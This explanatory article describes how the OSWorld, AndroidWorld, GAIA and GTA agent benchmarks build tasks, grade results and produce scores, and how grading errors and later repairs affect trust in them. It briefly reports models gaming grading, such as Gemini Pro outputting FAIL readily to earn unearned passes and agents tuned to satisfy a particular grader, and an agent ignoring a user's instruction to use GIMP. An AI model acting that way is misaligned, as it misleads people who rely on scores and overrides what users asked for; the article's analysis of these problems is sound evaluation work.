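# What the OSWorld, AndroidWorld, GAIA and GTA benchmarks measure, and how far their scores can be trusted

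## What an agent benchmark consists of

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act in several steps, by clicking, typing, running code or calling tools such as a web search. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with a procedure for deciding which ones an agent has completed. A run is one attempt at the whole collection. The success rate is the percentage of tasks that count as completed, and developers publish this number for readers to compare.

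OSWorld, AndroidWorld, GAIA and GTA are four of these collections. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on desktop programs such as spreadsheets and browsers, and *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2025) does much the same on Android phones. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) consists of questions whose answers an assistant has to find in web pages and attached files. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks built around photographs, tables and other images. How far the resulting percentages can be trusted depends on several parts of each benchmark, and a single task shows most of them.

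### One task from start to score

In a review of OSWorld, the research organisation Epoch AI shows a task that begins with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

Before the agent acts, a setup script has to create that starting state by fetching the presentation and opening it. OSWorld runs each task inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the software can return to a saved state, so changes made in one attempt don't carry over to the next. According to OSWorld's documentation, each task has one file, which holds the instruction, the setup commands and the details of the final check.

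The harness, which is the software around the model (some authors call it a "scaffold"), then sends the model the instruction and an observation, usually a picture of the screen. The model replies with an action. The harness carries it out, captures the changed screen and sends that back, and the cycle repeats. For the slides, the model might click the second-to-last thumbnail, hold Shift and click the last one, copy, paste, and look at the result. Xie and colleagues describe this formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes the computer's state and the model sees only part of that state. For example, a screenshot does not show slides beyond the edge of the window, or whether the file on disk matches the one on the screen.

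The loop stops when the model outputs DONE, outputs FAIL to mark the task as impossible, or reaches the step limit, which is the maximum number of actions the harness allows. Xie and colleagues set this limit at 15 in their experiments. FAIL is sometimes the correct response, since 30 of OSWorld's 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because they require a feature that the program lacks.

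A program called the grader then decides whether the agent succeeded. A copy of the OSWorld task files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains the whole procedure for a similar Impress task, which is to bold the text on slide 1 and to enlarge and underline the title. A script brings the Impress window to the front, waits half a second and presses Ctrl+S. The grader then compares the saved file with two gold files, which are finished presentations that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct, and passes the agent if either one matches. An agent that forgot to save can therefore still pass, and it doesn't matter whether it used menus, keyboard shortcuts or a script.

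The grader returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, or in some tasks a fraction for partial success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

### What the model sees and how it acts

A screenshot is the closest thing to what a person sees, but the model has to turn "the Tools menu" into a position in pixels. In a transcript in *ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, the model has to switch on auto-save in Impress. It left-clicks first at (251, 68), where the Tools menu is, and then at (268, 467), on the Options entry. A click slightly to one side opens something else. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V, a model of that time, and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them.

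The alternative is the accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen, which operating systems provide for screen readers. Each element comes with its name, position and size, so the model can read coordinates instead of estimating them. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the harness has to trim it first. Some programs also label their elements poorly. Some harnesses supply both the screenshot and the tree. Others draw numbered boxes on the screenshot and let the model answer with a number.

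OSWorld's original harness accepts actions as lines of Python that move the mouse to a point, click, type, scroll or press a key combination. Other harnesses let the model run code inside the application, which can greatly shorten a task. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) compares two agents that each put a spinning logo video on an Impress slide. One used menus and dialog boxes, and needed about forty steps to set the background, style the text, and insert and position the video. The other ran code within LibreOffice, and did the corresponding work and saved the file in three calls.

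Harnesses can also offer ready-made tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) added 158 tools to OSWorld through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. One tool call can install an extension in the code editor VS Code, which takes at least four steps by mouse and keyboard.

All this changes the score, by different amounts for different models. With those tools and a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed roughly two and a half times as many tasks as without them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with a limit of 50 steps, gained less than a tenth. In the original OSWorld experiments, GPT-4o completed more than twice as many tasks from the accessibility tree as from screenshots, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tree. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and this applies to newer models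 as well as these old ones.

An "OSWorld score" could come from different harnesses, because the benchmark's name does not specify one. Xie and colleagues gave the model its three most recent observations and actions. The task files on Hugging Face come with a prompt that allows 200 steps. Inspect Evals' *OSWorld*, an adaptation for the UK government's Inspect testing software, keeps one screenshot in the history by default and cuts the conversation off after 75 messages. It supports only 246 of the 369 tasks, partly because its virtual environment has no Chrome browser.

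The harness also affects scores outside desktop tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA with two harnesses and 14 models. OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting in one harness answered more questions correctly than o4-mini at its high setting in the other, for less than half the cost. The scores still have meaning, since a customer also gets a model inside some harness and may care only whether the pair works. But when two published scores come from different harnesses, it is a mistake to attribute the gap between them to the models alone.

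### Three ways to judge success

The obvious way to check the slides is to look at the presentation afterwards. OSWorld and AndroidWorld both inspect the end state like this. In OSWorld, a "getter" function fetches the evidence, such as a file, a browser setting or the text in a window, and a second function tests it. AndroidWorld's grader for "send a text message" looks for that message in the phone's messaging database. Newer benchmarks still do this. *OS-Omni* (2026), for example, grades spreadsheet tasks by reading cells, formulas and sheet order from the saved workbook.

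The great advantage of this method is that an agent can take any route to the correct result. Many earlier datasets stored one recorded demonstration per task and compared the agent's steps with it, so an agent that found another correct way lost marks. The method is laborious, however, because somebody has to write and test a check for almost every task. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours on each and wrote 134 different checking functions. A check also covers only what its author thought of. An agent that duplicated the two slides but also deleted an unrelated folder would probably pass, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do little to detect this kind of damage.

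Some tasks produce only an answer, not a changed file. One GAIA question is about the enrolment figure that a US government website lists for a particular clinical trial, and the expected answer is 90. Mialon and colleagues wrote every question to have one short correct answer, which can be a number, a few words, or a list of these. The grader removes small differences in format and then tests for a match. This is fast and cheap, and two people who run the grader on the same answers will get the same result. It also restricts the questions, because most office work does not end in a short answer. And the grader gives a correct answer the same mark whether the agent worked it out, guessed it, or found it in a leaked copy of the test.

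Benchmark builders often use a model as the judge when the result is a summary, a design or a session on a changing website. For tests on live websites, *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) gives a model the task description and the sequence of screenshots, and the model decides whether the agent succeeded. This method works for almost any task and needs no custom program, but the judging model makes mistakes. Mialon and colleagues point to subtle biases, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, and to the difficulty of using a weaker model to grade a stronger one. Rawles and colleagues call such judges "not fully reliable", which is partly why they read the phone's state instead.

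GTA can score an agent's steps as well as its result, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories. Wang and colleagues recorded a correct chain of tool calls for each task, along with reference answers.

### When the grader is wrong

Any of these methods can produce a false fail, where the grader marks a task as failed although the agent completed it, or a false pass, where it marks a task as done although the agent did not complete it.

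The slide task shows how easily a false fail can occur. According to LibreOffice's help pages, the Duplicate Slide command places the copy directly after the original. In a ten-slide presentation, an agent that applies the command to slide 9 and then to slide 10 ends up with the order 9, 9, 10, 10. An agent that copies both slides and pastes them after the last one gets 9, 10, 9, 10. Both are fair readings of the instruction, but a grader with only one of these orders in its gold file would fail the other. The authors can add a second gold file, as they did for the bold-text task, but only if they think of the other reading.

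False passes tend to come from checks that are too loose. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, tested its own graders with empty and corrupt files. The presentation graders gave these files zero, but some of the document and spreadsheet graders awarded them points. Yet the spreadsheet graders agreed best with human raters on ordinary work, with an average gap of about 4 points out of 100, compared with almost 10 for presentations. Agreement with human raters on ordinary work is evidence that a grader is reliable, but it does not rule out false passes.

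A short formula connects these errors to the published number. Let *s* be the true success rate, *f* the false-fail rate (the share of completed tasks that the grader rejects) and *g* the false-pass rate (the share of uncompleted tasks that it accepts). The measured success rate *m* is then

*m* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*g*

The first term is the completed work that passes, and the second is the uncompleted work that also passes. Researchers can estimate *f* and *g* by having people mark a sample. *WordEval* (2026) did this for 258 documents that agents had edited in Microsoft Word, taking the majority verdict of three people as the truth.

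Suppose, for illustration, that an agent really completes 85% of its tasks, and that the grader rejects 6% of good work and accepts 10% of bad work. Then *m* = 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.799 + 0.015 = 0.814. The published figure would be about 81%, nearly four points too low.

With the same error rates, a perfect agent would score 94% and one that never completed anything would score 10%, so a true difference of ten points between two agents shows up as 8.4. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true success rate *s* is *g*/(*f* + *g*), here 62.5%. The grader overstates success rates below that level and understates them above it. A grader whose errors did little harm when agents were weak can therefore make strong agents hard to measure, because most of the failures it still records are false.

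The formula treats *f* and *g* as fixed, but they may well differ between agents. An agent that edits files by script can leave them in a form that the grader's author did not expect, and one that has learned to satisfy a particular grader will get more false passes than one that has not. Averaging over many runs reduces the effect of luck but does not remove grading errors, because a grader with a wrong gold file rejects the same correct work every time.

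### The four benchmarks side by side

The task counts below come from the original papers. Most testers skip eight OSWorld tasks that need a Google Drive account and run the remaining 361. The name OSWorld also refers to more than one version. According to the project's website, a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, dates from 28 July 2025, and the separate OSWorld 2.0 from 26 June 2026.

| Benchmark | Year of paper | Tasks | What the agent operates | Method of judging |
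|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 2024 | 369 | A Linux desktop with office programs, a browser, email and image editing | A program inspects the end state |
| AndroidWorld | 2025 | 116 templates with changeable details | A simulated Android phone with 20 apps | A program inspects the phone's state |
| GAIA | 2023 | 466 | The web, attached files and whatever tools the harness supplies | Match with a short gold answer |
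| GTA | 2024 | 229 | 14 tools, among them text recognition, plotting and web search | Comparison with reference answers and recorded tool calls |

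## OSWorld's desktop tasks and how they are checked

Most of OSWorld's tasks began as questions or tutorials posted online. Xie and colleagues searched software manuals, how-to sites, video lessons and forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, and used view counts and votes to pick examples that many people had found useful. They turned each one into an instruction and made the files to go with it. Some instructions still sound like forum posts, such as one in which a user has closed the slide panel in Impress and writes "idk how to get it back please help".

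Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 84 came from older datasets, including GAIA. Nine computer science students, all authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours on the whole set. Two authors who had not written a given task then tried to complete it, and the team revised the tasks that caused trouble. They still missed many problems, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the large repair the maintainers later had to make.

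The tasks run on Ubuntu, a free version of Linux, and use eight applications plus the system's own tools. The table's last column gives the human testers' success rate in the original 2024 experiment.

| Application | Tasks | Impossible by design | Human success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | 61.7% |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 | 80.9% |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | 78.3% |
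| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 10 | 73.1% |
| Ubuntu's own tools | 24 | 5 | 75.0% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | 73.9% |
| VS Code (code editing) | 23 | 5 | 73.9% |
| VLC (video and music) | 17 | 3 | 70.6% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | 46.7% |
| Several applications together | 101 | 1 | 73.3% |
| All | 369 | 30 | 72.4% |

The 101 tasks that span several applications make up 27% of the set. In one, the agent must cut a five-second clip from a video with VLC and turn it into an animated GIF with GIMP. Xie and colleagues found few descriptions of such work online, so they combined existing examples and invented others based on daily life.

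Xie and colleagues make the eight Google Drive tasks optional because their setup can fail when the test machine's internet address changes.

OSWorld uses Ubuntu mainly because copyright prevents a public benchmark from freely distributing copies of Windows or macOS. Most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office, so the menus and buttons in OSWorld differ from the ones they know. Epoch AI suspects this matters little. If developers train their models mainly on the more popular programs, OSWorld scores may even understate what an agent can do on an ordinary office computer.

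### The virtual machine and its controls

Some tasks start in the middle of a user's work, so the setup script has to do more than open files. In one task, the user wants a screenshot pasted into a Writer document "where my cursor is located", so the script presses the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. According to XLANG Lab, this works only if Writer has finished loading the document, and several tasks used to start in the wrong state because a script ran too early.

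The screenshot is 1920 by 1080 pixels by default and includes the mouse pointer. Even after trimming, about a tenth of the accessibility trees that Xie and colleagues sampled took up more than 6,300 tokens, and the harness sends a new tree at every step.

The agent writes its actions in Python, using a library called pyautogui. For instance, `pyautogui.click(300, 540, button='right')` right-clicks at that point, and `pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies. One reply may contain several lines, so an agent can click on a field, type a name and press Enter in a single step. The agent can also output WAIT if a program is still loading.

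An agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still write and run its own programs. On Ubuntu, Ctrl+Alt+T opens a terminal, a window for typing commands, and the original prompt includes the machine's password so that the agent can install software.

### How the grader checks one task

The documentation for OSWorld includes the complete file for one Chrome task. The user is looking at a web page and wants it saved to the desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and no margins. The setup script starts Chrome, opens a connection through which outside software can inspect the browser, and loads a blog post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng. When the agent has finished, the grader works in three steps:

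1. A getter function called `vm_file` copies "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents _ Lil'Log.pdf" from the desktop of the virtual machine.
2. A second getter, `pdf_from_url`, makes a new PDF from the same web address. This is the gold file.
3. The function `compare_pdfs` compares the two files and returns a score between 0 and 1.

Making the gold file from the live page is sensible, because if Weng edits the post, the agent's PDF and the gold PDF both change. But the task file contains a fixed file name, and Chrome names the PDF after the page's title by default. If Weng changed the title, the first getter would find no file to copy, and an agent that did everything right would fail. The task file lists the chance of such outside changes as "medium".

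Other tasks need different evidence. In a bookkeeping task, the agent has to add recent transactions to a spreadsheet, and `compare_table` checks particular cell ranges against a gold spreadsheet. For an email that the user wants to leave unsent, the grader looks in the window's accessibility tree for the right addresses in the "To" field. The grader checks some VS Code tasks through an extension that Xie and colleagues wrote for the purpose, and many GIMP tasks by comparing images.

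The checks also vary in how much they cover. In one task, the user wants to delete the cookies that Amazon has saved, and the grader tests whether Chrome still has any from Amazon's domain. The simplified version that Xie and colleagues print checks nothing else, so an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would also pass, even though this would log the user out of every other website.

### The tasks that cannot be done

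The 30 impossible tasks make up 8.1% of the set. Some involve a feature that the developers removed from the program, and others involve one that never existed but that a real user thought did. Ten of the 30 are in GIMP, where they account for more than a third of the tasks. Since the correct response is FAIL, the grader has no file to inspect. In the OSWorld code, the checking function for these tasks, `infeasible`, is empty.

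Impossible tasks are worth including because people do ask for impossible things, and an assistant that says so is more useful than one that clicks around for half an hour or pretends to have succeeded. But an agent can pass these tasks by giving up. Xie and colleagues noticed that some models, such as Gemini Pro working from screenshots, output FAIL very readily and so were credited with passes they had not earned.

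An agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would score 8.1%. In the main results of the 2024 paper, only five of the 26 combinations of model and input scored higher. This matters much less for agents that score above 80%, since an agent that gave up too easily would gain far less on the tasks where FAIL is correct than it would lose on the other 339.

It is also hard to be sure that a task is impossible. XLANG Lab reports that a task to change VS Code's background counted as impossible until agents found an extension that did it. The maintainers have since added phrases such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions.

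### The 2024 experiment

The human testers were college students in computer science who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. Xie and colleagues do not report how many there were. The testers completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. For comparison, Xie and colleagues also tried 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier benchmark for agents on websites, where the median time was 35 seconds and the success rate was 88%.

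The published human scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, such as 267 of 369 overall and 7 of 15 in Thunderbird, which suggests that they come from a single attempt at each task. The scores for individual applications are therefore rough, since one more success in Thunderbird would have added nearly seven points. The students completed 85% of the tasks that took less than a minute, but only 50% of those that took more than three minutes.

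The 72% score that developers often treat as "human level" comes from students who were learning the software as they went. Someone who edits spreadsheets every day would presumably do better. Epoch AI assumes that the students' failures came from a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks, so some may not have been their fault. The maintainers have since changed many of the tasks. An agent that scores 80% has probably overtaken a student who is new to GIMP, which is an achievement, but the score is little evidence of how the agent compares with experienced workers.

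In 2024 the agents fell far short of even this. The best, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the tasks, using the accessibility tree without screenshots. No agent given only screenshots completed more than 6%.

Inaccurate clicks were the most common problem, and they caused others. An agent that missed a button often kept clicking in the same wrong place until it ran out of steps, or accidentally opened a pop-up or an unrelated program and could not get back to the task.

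The models also knew little about the software. Asked to darken a photo in GIMP, GPT-4V opened the correct menu but had to guess where the brightness option was. It opened and cancelled the dialogs for shadows, exposure, colour balance and colour temperature, and never reached the right one. Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many other benchmarks of the time, mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

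Small changes to the screen made the agent much less successful. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their agent succeeded 51% of the time, and then moved the window, shrank it, or covered the screen with other programs. The success rate fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change. People hardly notice these changes, because they just drag the window back.

### How much work a task takes

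A success rate is easier to interpret if you know how long the tasks are. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives a short sequence of human actions for every task, where an action is a click, a text entry or a key press. Two graduate students took the steps from the original tutorial or forum answer if there was one, and otherwise worked them out themselves. They checked each other's sequences, then performed them in the virtual machine to make sure the grader passed them. They could use keyboard shortcuts, but outside the system tasks they used scripts only if the original source did.

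The average number of actions per task ranges from 4.6 in GIMP to 13.6 in Calc. Epoch AI, which draws on this work, gives a median of 6 for the whole benchmark. A typical task of that length is to fill the background layer of an image with green without changing the object in front. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, which takes 104 actions, is to mark a set of multiple-choice English exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

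Most OSWorld tasks are small pieces of office work that would take a person a few minutes. Tasks in the separate OSWorld 2.0 benchmark take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

Abhyankar and colleagues also used their sequences to measure how directly agents work. They give an agent credit for each completed task according to the formula

credit = *h* / *a*

where *h* is the number of actions in the human sequence and *a* is the number of steps that the agent took. A failed task gets no credit, and the average over all tasks is the efficiency score. An agent that completed everything, but took twice as many steps as the human sequence each time, would have a success rate of 100% and an efficiency score of 50%.

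Agent S2, a framework running Google's Gemini 2.5, had a success rate of 41.4% and an efficiency score of 28.2%. The efficiency score fell to 17.4% under a stricter count, which treats all the actions a person could perform after one look at the screen, such as clicking on a cell and typing a formula, as one step. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the leading agents of early 2025 took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary on the tasks they completed.

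Those extra steps take time. One agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a person less than 30 seconds. In a detailed study of 37 tasks, calls to the model to plan the next step and review the last one took between 75% and 94% of the time. OSWorld's success rate doesn't account for time, so a pass after 12 minutes counts the same as a pass after 30 seconds.

### Clicking or writing code

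An agent can often complete a task more quickly with code than by clicking. In one task, the user wants every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. A person would do this in Calc, but an agent can find out which file is open and change it with a few lines of Python.

For Epoch AI's review, one author went through every OSWorld task to see how common this is, and a second checked a random sample. They concluded that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal. In some of these, the user asks for a terminal solution, such as help with closing a frozen program from the command line. Others can also be done through menus, such as installing a VS Code extension, which takes one command. Another 30% or so would naturally be done in the graphical interface, but terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of that work. By these estimates, which depend on the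 reviewers' judgment, almost half of the benchmark is within reach of an agent that codes well but is poor at using a graphical interface.

This makes a rise in the score hard to explain. Suppose a new model completes 90% of the tasks in this scriptable group, up from 60% for its predecessor, and the two are equally good at everything else. The OSWorld score would rise by 13.5 points (0.45 × 30), even though the new model is no better at finding and clicking buttons. This could realistically happen, because developers have put a lot of effort into coding ability in the last two years.

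The pattern was already there in 2024. GPT-4o with both screenshots and the accessibility tree completed 42% of the system tasks, many of which suit the command line, but only 6% of the office tasks. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4V to extract subtitles from a video, it opened a terminal and did so with two commands. On another task, the user told the agent to "use GIMP" to cut out part of a video, but it used a command-line program instead.

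Epoch AI thinks that terminal tasks belong in a broad test of computer use, since using a terminal is part of using a computer. Skilled people also write a script when they have five hundred cells to change, and the user with the blank cells wanted them filled, whether by clicking or by script. On this view, the grader is right to accept any method.

By contrast, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents mostly avoid the interface, and that what they learn by working around it does not carry over to messier software. One of its examples of what users want is filing taxes on a government website, which has forms and buttons but no convenient file for a script to edit.

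Both views are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the agent is for. The overall OSWorld score is a fair guide if the agent will process files on a computer where it may run code. For work in a locked-down company program, the success rate on tasks that scripts cannot shorten would be more useful, but the overall score does not show it.

Examining the agents' steps more closely would also help. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses judging models to decide which ones an agent reached. This can distinguish, for example, an agent that mistypes from one that misclicks, whereas an end-state grader would record the same failure for both. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld.

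### The best verified results

Anyone can publish an OSWorld score, but to get onto the official OSWorld-Verified list, a developer has to let Xie and colleagues run the agent. Developers at institutions that Xie and colleagues trust can instead send them records of what the agent did. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official list as of 7 August 2026.

The top result is 90.2%, by an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, dated 25 July 2026. The agent is an agentic framework, meaning it organises one or more models into a larger workflow, and it can run code directly as well as click. The best result for a model without such a framework is 86.0%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 1 August. It had neither the accessibility tree nor a separate channel for running code. Both results come from single runs with a limit of 100 steps. Steel.dev, which mostly tracks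 developers' self-reported scores, listed nothing above 86.1% in October 2026.

Even without a code channel, Fable 5 could have opened a terminal and run code instead of clicking, as any agent with a keyboard can. In an earlier test, Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 did this to install two Python packages for handling spreadsheets and data, although it had no tool for running code.

Still, scripts cannot account for all of a score this high. If Epoch AI's estimates hold for the current tasks, and Fable 5 completed all of the scriptable 45%, it must also have completed about three quarters of the remaining tasks to reach 86%. Most of the remaining tasks require real work in the graphical interface, where the best screenshot-based agent of 2024 failed more than nine times out of ten.

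## Errors found in OSWorld and the 2025 repair

An agent can fail an OSWorld task without doing anything wrong. Since the benchmark's release, outside researchers and the companies whose agents it scores have reported hundreds of faults in the tasks and graders. Most of the known faults cause false fails.

### Websites and setup scripts

Some tasks stopped working because a website changed. One required exporting results from speedtest.net, an internet speed test, as a CSV file (a table in plain text). According to XLANG Lab, the site later removed the export feature, which made the original task impossible. Other sites still have what the task needs but can block the agent. Some show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and NBA.com blocks visitors from certain regions. Whether an agent passes such a task can therefore depend on the IP address of the machine it runs on.

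A change to a website can also break the grader without making the task harder. In an example from Epoch AI, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader finds page elements by their XPaths, which describe exact positions in the page's code, such as the second link in the third box. If TripAdvisor adds another box further up, the grader looks in the wrong place and fails an agent that ran the correct search.

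Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. They report that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. But 13 is 28% of 46, so UI-TARS would have had to pass all 13 tasks had they worked, which is unlikely for an agent that scored 40% on the whole benchmark after the repair. The 28 points are better read as the most that the broken tasks could have lowered any agent's Chrome score. On the full set of 369 tasks, they could have lowered a score by at most 3.5 points.

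Setup can go wrong even when no website has changed. On XLANG Lab's cloud machines, LibreOffice at first took a minute to open, while the script that positions the cursor in the Writer task finishes almost at once. If the script runs before LibreOffice is ready, the cursor is left in the wrong place, and an agent that pastes the screenshot at the cursor, as the user asked, still fails.

### Ambiguous instructions and rejected solutions

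One Impress task begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and makes similar requests for slides 4 and 5. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several text boxes form a single group, so it is also unclear what counts as the first one. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers considered the task fatally ambiguous. The other guessed that the user wanted to align only the text in the top box, which is what the grader checks for. Reviewers who knew more about making slides, images or code generally found the instructions less ambiguous.

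Guessing what someone means is a different skill from operating software. It is useful because real users are often vague, but Epoch AI was surprised by how often it was the hardest part of a task. Epoch AI estimates that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because the students failed that share in the 2024 experiment. This is a rough limit at best, since the students also failed for other reasons and may have guessed correctly on many ambiguous tasks.

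Some instructions don't make clear what the task requires. In one, the user wants to know which films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" they haven't seen, but the reviewers could not tell which list was meant. In another, the user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks, "What should I do?" An agent passes only if it makes the change in the browser, though the natural response to the question is to explain the steps.

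Even a clear instruction can have several correct results. In one task, the user wants the first two paragraphs of a document double-spaced, and there is an empty line between them. An agent that selects the paragraphs one at a time leaves the empty line unchanged, while an agent that selects both at once changes its spacing too. XLANG Lab lists this task among its false fails and concludes that both results should pass. A task to join two CSV files had a similar problem because the instruction didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row.

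Sometimes the grader checks for something the user never mentioned. In a car-rental task, the user asks for the cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The grader also requires the time to be 12 PM on both days, so an agent that chooses 10 AM fails even though it did what the user asked.

### Wrong gold answers and loose checks

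In another task, the user wants code that fills the empty cells in a table with the average, finds the "medium price" (presumably the median), and saves the result in a text file. The gold answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI recalculated it and got 25.27. An agent that calculates correctly therefore fails, and it could probably pass only by making the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer. The error is easy to fix, but a reviewer has to redo the calculation to find it.

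The zoom task has the opposite problem. A spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, with cells so big that the user can't click on the right one and wants to "zoom out a little bit". The grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI found that one click in the wrong place on the zoom bar can shrink the sheet to 10%, which makes it useless, and the agent would still pass.

### The repair of July 2025

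XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, collected about 300 reports of problems and then released a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified. The reports came from the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, and from Simular, which makes the Agent S framework. HUD, which runs a platform for testing computer-use agents, and a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong also contributed.

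About ten people worked on the repair for roughly two months. If they worked full time, that is around 3,200 hours, compared with the 1,800 hours it took to create the benchmark. The team had already spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release. It concluded that reliable grading "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

XLANG Lab mostly changed the graders and left the tasks alone where it could, so that new scores would stay close to old ones. The changes included:

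- **Web pages:** Some graders now check the address of the page that the agent reached instead of the page's code, and accept an approximate match.
- **Documents:** The function that compares Word files can give a score between 0 and 1 instead of all or nothing, and the one for images in PDFs ignores tiny visual differences.
- **Spreadsheets:** Graders ignore formatting that doesn't affect the content, such as a "$" sign in a price column.
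- **Colours:** If the user wants a purple background, the grader accepts a range of purples.
- **Several right answers:** Some tasks have gained extra gold files.

The team also fixed the setup commands that open files, so that a script waits for a file to open before doing anything else. For tasks on heavily protected websites, the team sometimes switched to a similar site, for example from the ticket seller SeatGeek to Ticketek. Booking tasks needed new date ranges because the old ones had expired.

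When changing the grader was not enough, XLANG Lab edited the instruction, usually to add a file name, a format or an exact measurement. Some GIMP tasks, for example, did not make clear whether the user wanted to resize the whole image or only one layer.

Nearly all of the listed grader changes make the graders more lenient. This is to be expected, because the companies reporting problems had good reason to report tasks that their agents unfairly failed, but little reason to report tasks that their agents unfairly passed. The changes may all be fair, but the process was much better suited to finding graders that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. The zoom task's loose check, for example, was still there when Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after the repair.

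### Cloud machines and central testing

Testers originally ran OSWorld on their own computers, using the virtual-machine program VMware. A complete run could take more than ten hours. XLANG Lab also noticed that scores depended partly on the computer's speed. For example, a slow machine may still be opening a program when the agent takes its next screenshot.

XLANG Lab therefore added support for Amazon's cloud service, where up to 50 virtual machines can work through the tasks at once. According to the OSWorld website, a run takes less than an hour. Testers can also all rent the same type of machine, which removes one source of differences between scores. The team moved the task files and gold files from Google Drive to Hugging Face because Google temporarily blocked downloads when too many people wanted them, and a block during a run could spoil the results.

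The maintainers also offered to run other developers' agents themselves. Until then, people who found a faulty task had little reason to report it, because they could fix their own copy. XLANG Lab writes that some modified tasks to get higher scores, which made results harder to compare.

To get a verified score, a developer has to let XLANG Lab publish the agent's code, but can keep access to the underlying model private. Unverified scores still circulate, so central testing only helps readers who check whether a score is verified.

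### Outside audits

Zhu and colleagues identified the 13 broken Chrome tasks as part of a wider project. They studied 17 agent benchmarks and used the problems they found to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether tasks are fair and solvable, whether the grading is correct, and whether results are reported properly. They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including OSWorld and GAIA, and designed experiments to test the problems it revealed.

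OSWorld met 8 of the 10 requirements for tasks, 2 of the 3 that applied to its graders, and 6 of the 13 for reporting. It lost points because some graders depend on live web pages and the graders do not check for harmful extra actions. It also has no "oracle solver", a program that completes every task automatically. The maintainers could use one to run the whole benchmark every week and quickly notice when a website had broken something.

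A weakness of the checklist is that some of its points rest on what a benchmark's creators wrote about their procedures. Zhu and colleagues cited the original OSWorld paper when they gave the benchmark credit for accepting every correct end state. In the same month, XLANG Lab published its fixes for tasks that rejected some correct end states. The checklist is a good guide to whether a team took sensible precautions, but it can't replace looking at the tasks.

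Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld's tasks, with one reviewer inspecting every task and the other a sample. It based its published percentages on how often the two agreed. Epoch AI concluded that about 10% of tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate it considers normal for an AI benchmark. The estimate depends on judgment, particularly for ambiguous instructions, but requiring agreement should have excluded some of the weaker cases.

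In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect more than 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including OSWorld-Verified but not AndroidWorld, GAIA or GTA. For each task, the model read the instruction, the gold answer and the grader's code, then judged whether competent people who saw only the instruction could reliably produce something the grader would accept.

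The model found major problems in 60 of OSWorld-Verified's 369 tasks, or 16%. In these tasks, the instruction leaves out something that even an expert couldn't infer, or the grader tests for the wrong thing. Another 75 tasks had only minor problems, which a careful person could work around. The audit cost about 80 cents per task, or around $300 in total.

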